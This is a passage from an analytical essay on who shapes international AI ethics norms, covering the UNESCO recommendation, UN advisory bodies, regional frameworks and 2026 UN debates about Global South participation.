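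This objection applies only partly to the op-ed. Gupta and Heath put "Global South" in quotation marks and also asked for voices from historically marginalised communities, wherever they live. But when they judged ethics bodies, they checked only which regions were represented. Naming particular communities is easier for a researcher choosing a case study than for UNICEF filling eleven seats. One way to address this would be to choose members according to the subject under discussion. A panel on identity systems, for instance, could look for people whom such systems had excluded, and would then have reason to hear from the Nubian Rights Forum as well as the Kenyan government.

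### Shared standards and local values

The op-ed did not explain how international definitions could fit with values that differ by place. The works above give examples of such differences. Chan and colleagues cite research on fairness in India, where several people often share one phone. A fairness test designed in the West may assume that each record describes one person, and will give misleading results when a record describes a whole family. A Nigerian interviewee told Radiya-Dixit and Christin that data protection was an agenda of the Global North. He said that people like him did care about privacy "in our own way", and might worry about it on behalf of their siblings, mother or neighbours.

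These examples call for different solutions. In the Indian case, people could agree about what fairness is and still need a different test, so a global standard could require developers to check what their data represent in each country. The Nigerian's point is closer to a disagreement about the value itself. A law that gives individuals control over their own data does not obviously protect a family, and local testing would not fix that.

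In Heath's summary, Arun answers that international human rights law offers "a standard and a threshold". Every country would have to meet the same minimum but could still differ above it. One way to apply this would be to require governments and companies to assess the effect on human rights, and consult the public, when they design a new AI system or take an existing one into a new market. That would have required an earlier assessment in Myanmar, where BSR's came only after people had used Facebook to incite violence.

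Human rights law is not neutral either. Png cites legal scholars who trace many concepts in international law to the colonial period, but she also cites political scientists who reject the idea that the South had no part in founding the United Nations or shaping its norms. Gwagwa and Mollema note that the UN's member states agreed on human rights standards in Vienna in 1993. That agreement gives these rights a much better claim to be a common minimum than principles from a company or an expert panel, even if governments interpret the rights very differently.

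Gwagwa and Mollema, of Utrecht University, make a more detailed proposal. They fear that the United States, the European Union and China will write the rules for everyone else. Poorer countries would then face "cultural imposition", having to accept foreign rules and systems and the values built into them. They would also face "hermeneutical injustice", which here means that others dismiss their ways of understanding AI and its harms.

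To prevent this, they want states to reach two agreements. States would first agree, in broad terms, on the main benefits and harms they share. Gwagwa and Mollema mention AI's use of energy and water, the movement of data across borders, and the data rights of social groups as well as individuals, which would cover the Nigerian's concern. States would then agree on a procedure for coordinating their rules and on a few essential standards, which each region could adapt. The order matters because standards will not cover a harm that nobody has recognised.

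This would remove most of the tension in the op-ed. For example, countries can agree that a developer must be open about how a system works and leave each regulator to decide what counts as a good explanation. Png similarly suggests standards that are "comparable rather than universal".

The main danger of local adaptation is that a government could use it as an excuse, for example by describing the surveillance of a minority as part of its culture. People in that minority would have few ways to object. Gwagwa and Mollema recognise that letting countries choose their values could widen the gaps between them, and they want the United Nations to have binding or at least strong powers. They also doubt that the most powerful countries will converge, which makes it unlikely that the UN will get such powers. Arun's threshold would help in principle, because local adaptation could not go below it.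 The two proposals work better together, but both still need somebody to enforce them.

The op-ed may also exaggerate how often values clash. In Myanmar, the complaints were mostly about enforcement, not Facebook's written rules. If that is typical, countries may find it fairly easy to agree on standards, and local people will be needed most when those standards are applied.

### The institute's later position

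By 2025, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute had moved closer to its critics' position. In *Beyond Consultation*, Butalid (2025) set out the institute's contribution to a forum that the University of Victoria and the Canadian Senate held that year. He argued that meaningful inclusion requires "co-creation rather than traditional consultation". He said Indigenous, racialised, rural and low-income people should help define what fairness and accountability mean, and be involved throughout a system's development, not only at the end.

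The institute's 2020 meetups would not have met this standard. Anybody could register for the sessions on publication norms, but there is no sign that participants could change the question or approve the final recommendations. Butalid mentions the early Montreal meetups as part of an effort to help the public understand AI's effects on society. This is a more modest purpose than the op-ed gave the online meetups, which it presented as a different approach to the field's lack of regional diversity.

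The institute's geographical focus had also narrowed. Butalid names particular communities, much as Radiya-Dixit and Christin recommend, but he is writing about Canadian policy and does not return to the question of who writes global guidelines. He also does not say who would decide if a community and a developer defined fairness differently.

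## Who has set AI norms from 2021 to 2026

Far more countries take part in discussions of AI norms now than in 2020. The two largest studies of the imbalance don't measure that change well, because much of the material they count is older.

Roche and colleagues took their sample from a list of AI policies that the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, keeps on its website. The 463 documents came from 55 countries and several international bodies, and appeared between 2010 and May 2021, most of them in 2018 and 2019. The United States, Britain and Germany supplied 149, and the European Union, the Council of Europe and the United Nations another 124.

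Software then searched each text for eleven groups of terms, including "Global South", "developing countries", "Africa" and "sustainable". Just under a third of the documents contained none of them. "Global South" and its variants appeared in 5.4%, and "developing countries" and similar phrases in 22%. Roche and colleagues rated only 43 documents as giving the subject much attention. The UN, mainly through UNESCO, issued more of those 43 than any country, while Britain, the second-largest source of documents overall, issued none.

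These figures are rough. "Sustainable" was the most common match, at 49%, but a government can promise sustainable growth without considering poorer countries. A paper about the digital divide could score nothing, because Roche and colleagues left that phrase out. The Council of Europe's staff may also find European documents more easily than others. Still, Roche and colleagues cite a separate review by Corrêa and others, which found much the same gap as Jobin and colleagues did in a sample more than twice as large. Less than 5% of its 200 guidelines came from regions such as South America, Africa and Oceania.

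Academic work on AI ethics is at least as concentrated. Safir and others studied who cites and works with whom in nearly 6,000 AI ethics publications from 1960 to 2024. According to Gates Cambridge's *Global South voices ‘marginalised in AI Ethics’* (2025), 44 of the top 50 institutions were in Europe or North America, four in Australia and two in Asia. Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East had none. This is more concentrated than AI research in general, where East Asia already had a large share in 2018. But a top 50 leaves out smaller institutions, where newcomers would appear first, and a total covering 64 years can hide a recent change. Like the 2019 count of guidelines, the ranking records where institutions are, not where their people come from.

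A paper on research collaboration, in the programme for NomadIT's *AI governance as epistemic contestation* (2026), reports that new centres have joined the upper tier of the research system, but that the conditions for benefiting from this remain unequal. The institutions that write AI norms have a similar history.

### UNESCO's recommendation

In March 2020, six months before the op-ed appeared, UNESCO's Director-General appointed a geographically balanced group of 24 independent experts from all of the agency's regions. Gupta and Heath would have had little reason to object to its membership. The group wrote a first draft in about six weeks. A consultation that summer included meetings in each region and, according to UNESCO, drew more than 800 online responses.

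UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes how governments then took over from the experts. Governments received the draft in September 2020, and 48 member states sent comments, which UNESCO's staff worked into the text. Delegates from 102 member states negotiated it online in April and June 2021. The April session covered so little of the draft that experts from 70 countries held another 12 days of talks on more than 300 proposed amendments. These experts could suggest wording, but only the full meeting could approve it. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time and could only observe.

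All 193 UNESCO member states adopted the recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. About 90 therefore approved the text without attending the meeting where it was negotiated.

In one case, the breadth of the process clearly influenced the text. When Britain asked for the source of the recommendation's passage on living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies, the rapporteur named Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are human through other people, and cited three scholars of African thought. Ideas from outside Europe and North America can rarely be traced into a global guideline this precisely. It is much less clear whether the passage has changed how anybody builds AI, since the recommendation isn't binding.

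Governments also removed the word "right" from the draft's passages on access to information and on being told about algorithmic processing. Some states preferred to keep to the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the delegates agreed to the change. The balanced panel of experts that had written the draft had no vote on it.

### The United Nations bodies

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI was just as broad but had less power, because it could only analyse and make recommendations, which governments could ignore. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the Secretary-General convened it in October 2023 for twelve months and chose 39 members from 33 countries out of over 2,000 nominations.

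The UN body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, contains the best-known figure on exclusion. Of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, seven countries were party to all and 118, mostly in the Global South, were party to none. According to a footnote, the count excludes UNESCO's recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. The 118 countries were therefore absent from groups that mostly choose their own members, but not from every discussion of AI norms. The figure also depends on which seven initiatives were chosen.

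Even so, this is better evidence than the location of a guideline's publisher, because it records which governments joined. But it doesn't show which governments wrote the rules. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists Egypt, Peru and three other countries that follow the OECD's AI principles, which OECD members wrote, without belonging to the OECD. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty, but none of them had signed it by July 2025, so a count of parties at that date would leave them out.

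In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a framework for international cooperation on digital policy. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, so every member state had a chance to object. The Compact called for a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, and the UN has since set up both.

The Secretary-General drew up a list of independent experts to serve three-year terms on the UN's AI panel, and the General Assembly made the final decision, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. This gave governments from every region control over the appointments, whereas no government outside the host institute's circle had such control over the consortium that Gupta and Heath criticised. The panel assesses the evidence on AI and does not write rules.

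The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people from countries including Uganda, Japan, Russia and Germany, but some members work for large technology companies. The Ethiopian nominee, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, is a scientist at Microsoft, and a French nominee, Joelle Barral, is a director at Google DeepMind. The Russian member works for the bank Sberbank and chairs his country's AI ethics commission. The Ugandan member, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, heads an AI centre at Makerere University. A count by region would treat Tadesse and Nakatumba Nabende as two African voices, although Tadesse works for an American company that the panel may need to assess. He may well be an excellent member, but his nationality alone does not make the panel independent of the large companies.

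The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told the meeting that every nation needs a seat at the table. The co-chairs wrote a non-binding summary afterwards. A second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

Civil society groups from the South wanted something other than seats. Three days before the meeting, Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* (2026) made five demands:

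- End "AI extractivism", by which the groups mean taking labour, minerals, land, energy and water from poorer countries for AI.
- Apply "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI, a principle from climate agreements under which every country has duties but richer ones have more.
- Hold companies to account for harm along the whole chain that produces data and AI.
- Design rules for data that make the world more equal.
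- Pay for publicly owned computing power that all countries can use.

Png had expected people from the South to put mining, labelling work and data centres on the agenda if they helped to set it, and the list supports this. The demands had also changed considerably since 2020, since a government could grant everything the op-ed asked of ethics bodies without meeting any of the five demands on the list. The UN has made some progress on the last one. A network of training centres has nominees in more than twenty countries, and Guterres has proposed a three-billion-dollar fund for AI. However, the fund is still only a proposal, and the Dialogue had no power to raise money.

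### Regional frameworks and European law

Governments outside the richest countries have also begun to write their own frameworks, where they decide the text themselves. Okolo and Raji compare three regional ones, none of them binding:

| Framework | How it sorts the risks of AI | Closest outside model |
|---|---|---|
| Santiago Declaration, Latin America and the Caribbean (October 2023) | It has no risk categories | UNESCO's recommendation, whose ten principles it adopts |
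| ASEAN guide, Southeast Asia (February 2024) | Three levels, according to how much human control a system needs | The OECD's principles and the EU's AI Act |
| African Union strategy (July 2024) | Environmental, system-level and structural risks, and risks to African values | None, though some wording resembles the EU's AI Act |

The African strategy is the most distinctive, with two main categories that a panel in Brussels would probably not have chosen. The environmental category covers electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres that threaten water supplies. Okolo and Raji connect it to the continent's experience of foreign mining and oil companies. The other category, "Risks to African values", includes misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge. Pacific island countries, by contrast, had no AI framework of their own by mid-2025, although Fiji planned one by 2027.

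Some of these efforts still depend on outside organizations. In April 2025, Rwanda held a summit in partnership with the World Economic Forum, which was also well represented on UNICEF's advisory board. The summit produced a proposal for a $60 billion fund and the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed.

National laws show a stronger outside influence. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable. Chile's bill uses almost the same four levels, Mexico's has three, and Brazil's covers "excessive" and "high" risk. Okolo and Raji see this as part of the "Brussels Effect", the spread of EU rules to countries that had no part in making them. Companies that sell in Europe often find it simpler to follow one set of rules everywhere, and legislators elsewhere can copy a law that already exists. Okolo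 and Raji cite critics who worry that the copies will not suit local conditions, or that governments will lack the staff to enforce them.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to pressure. A small legislature might borrow the EU's categories because they are sensible and writing new ones is expensive. Countries also depart from the model when they want to. Nigeria's main AI bill has no risk levels. A bill in Argentina followed the European approach, but by September 2026 President Javier Milei was promising not to regulate AI pre-emptively.

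### What governments said in September 2026

Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN's annual meetings that month, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The increase reflects growing attention to AI but doesn't indicate whether anyone listened to what the delegations said.

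Several governments made almost the same complaint as the op-ed. The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive norms they had little part in creating. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister asked for an African stake in the rules and linked it to the continent's minerals, which gives the request some bargaining power that it would lack if it appealed only to fairness.

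Non-Western governments disagreed about what the rules should be. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from eleven countries. Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models in line with its goals. Nigeria's vice president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," and listed what AI could do for health care and farming. South Africa's emphasis was different, so even a single representative for Africa would have had to choose between the two.

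The sharpest disagreement was over frontier AI, the most advanced models. On 21 September, Finland and Norway published a call to test such models before release, with independent evaluation and common standards, and to explore a new international institution. Norway's government said 22 leaders supported it at the start. Others had called for slowing development. On 23 September, Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took those calls for a slowdown seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control who gets the technology.

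Dar's worry is reasonable, because a limit on new models would leave the existing leaders in front. But this does not show that pacing is wrong. Pakistan has an interest in safety as well as access, because it would have few means of protecting itself if a frontier model caused a disaster. A slowdown would answer most of Dar's objection if it came with access to existing models and a vote on when to end it. None of the governments that Jahangir and Hendrix quote offered such a deal.

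### Companies and smaller forums

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also addressed the Security Council session. Companies arguably have more influence on AI norms than most of the governments represented there, because they decide how their models behave. Okolo and Raji argue that models like GPT-4 become de facto standards that other countries must use whether or not the models suit them.

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed making this role official through a standards body, funded by AI companies, that would vet frontier models before they reach the American market. He modelled it on FINRA, the body through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers. In The Global, Emrys Schoemaker describes the proposed body as answerable to Washington.

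People elsewhere would probably benefit if it stopped a dangerous model. But nobody would be obliged to reply to a Nigerian official who wanted the tests to cover Yoruba, or to check how a model advises a farmer with a slow phone. The funding is a separate problem, since an industry that pays its own examiners may get lenient ones, wherever they come from.

There is nevertheless a good case for small forums. UNESCO's member states asked for a recommendation in November 2019 and adopted it two years later, although the experts needed only six weeks for the first draft. Frontier models change a great deal in two years. Control over them is also concentrated in the United States and China, as Stanford HAI's count of notable models showed. An agreement between a few governments and companies could therefore cover most of the leading systems, and another 180 signatures would do little to help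 enforce it. Testing these models takes rare expertise and access to confidential details that companies would be reluctant to share with every government.

Some governments might also use their place in negotiations to weaken the rules. During UNESCO's negotiations, Iran and Russia tried to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights. Iran also wanted states, not only the people affected, to be told when an algorithm was making a decision. Forums that exclude such governments avoid these disputes.

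But UNESCO's record is also the best reply on this point, because both attempts failed. Most delegations wanted to keep the original wording on human rights, and it stayed. The stakes were low, and Iran and Russia might have fought harder over a binding treaty. Even so, distrust of a few governments is a weak reason to leave out 118 governments.

Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, replies more generally that standards reflect the assumptions of the people who write them, and the burden of adapting falls on everyone else. He argues that small forums choose their own members, so countries outside them have no standing to object, and by the time they join, the early choices may be too hard to undo. He applies this to both Chinese and American projects. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29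 members and aimed it at the Global South. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that coordinates chip and mineral supplies and admits countries according to their political alignment.

The argument for small forums seems strongest for emergency work on frontier models, such as testing them for dangerous abilities before release. It is much weaker for rules on how schools, hospitals and welfare offices use AI, because those rules depend on local knowledge and a delay of a year or two does less damage. The countries with the leading laboratories also have no special insight into Kenya's identity system, for example.

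The next dispute over this division is about the scope of the UN's mandatory 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. The Compact requires the "meaningful participation of all stakeholders" in the review, a phrase close to Gupta and Heath's own. Officials appointed by the President of the General Assembly will run it. A narrow review would check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs. Schoemaker wants a wide one, which would also judge the smaller forums against expectations that all countries had helped to set. He works for the UN's university, so he may favour a larger UN role. The members of those forums also have little reason to accept such a judgement, and the UN could not force them to change.

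More practically, Schoemaker asks for funding. Every member state can already speak at the UN, but some cannot afford to send anyone to the negotiations, and others lack the expertise at home to follow a technical draft. He wants the UN to fund that expertise while it opens the review to more participants, because either step would achieve little without the other.
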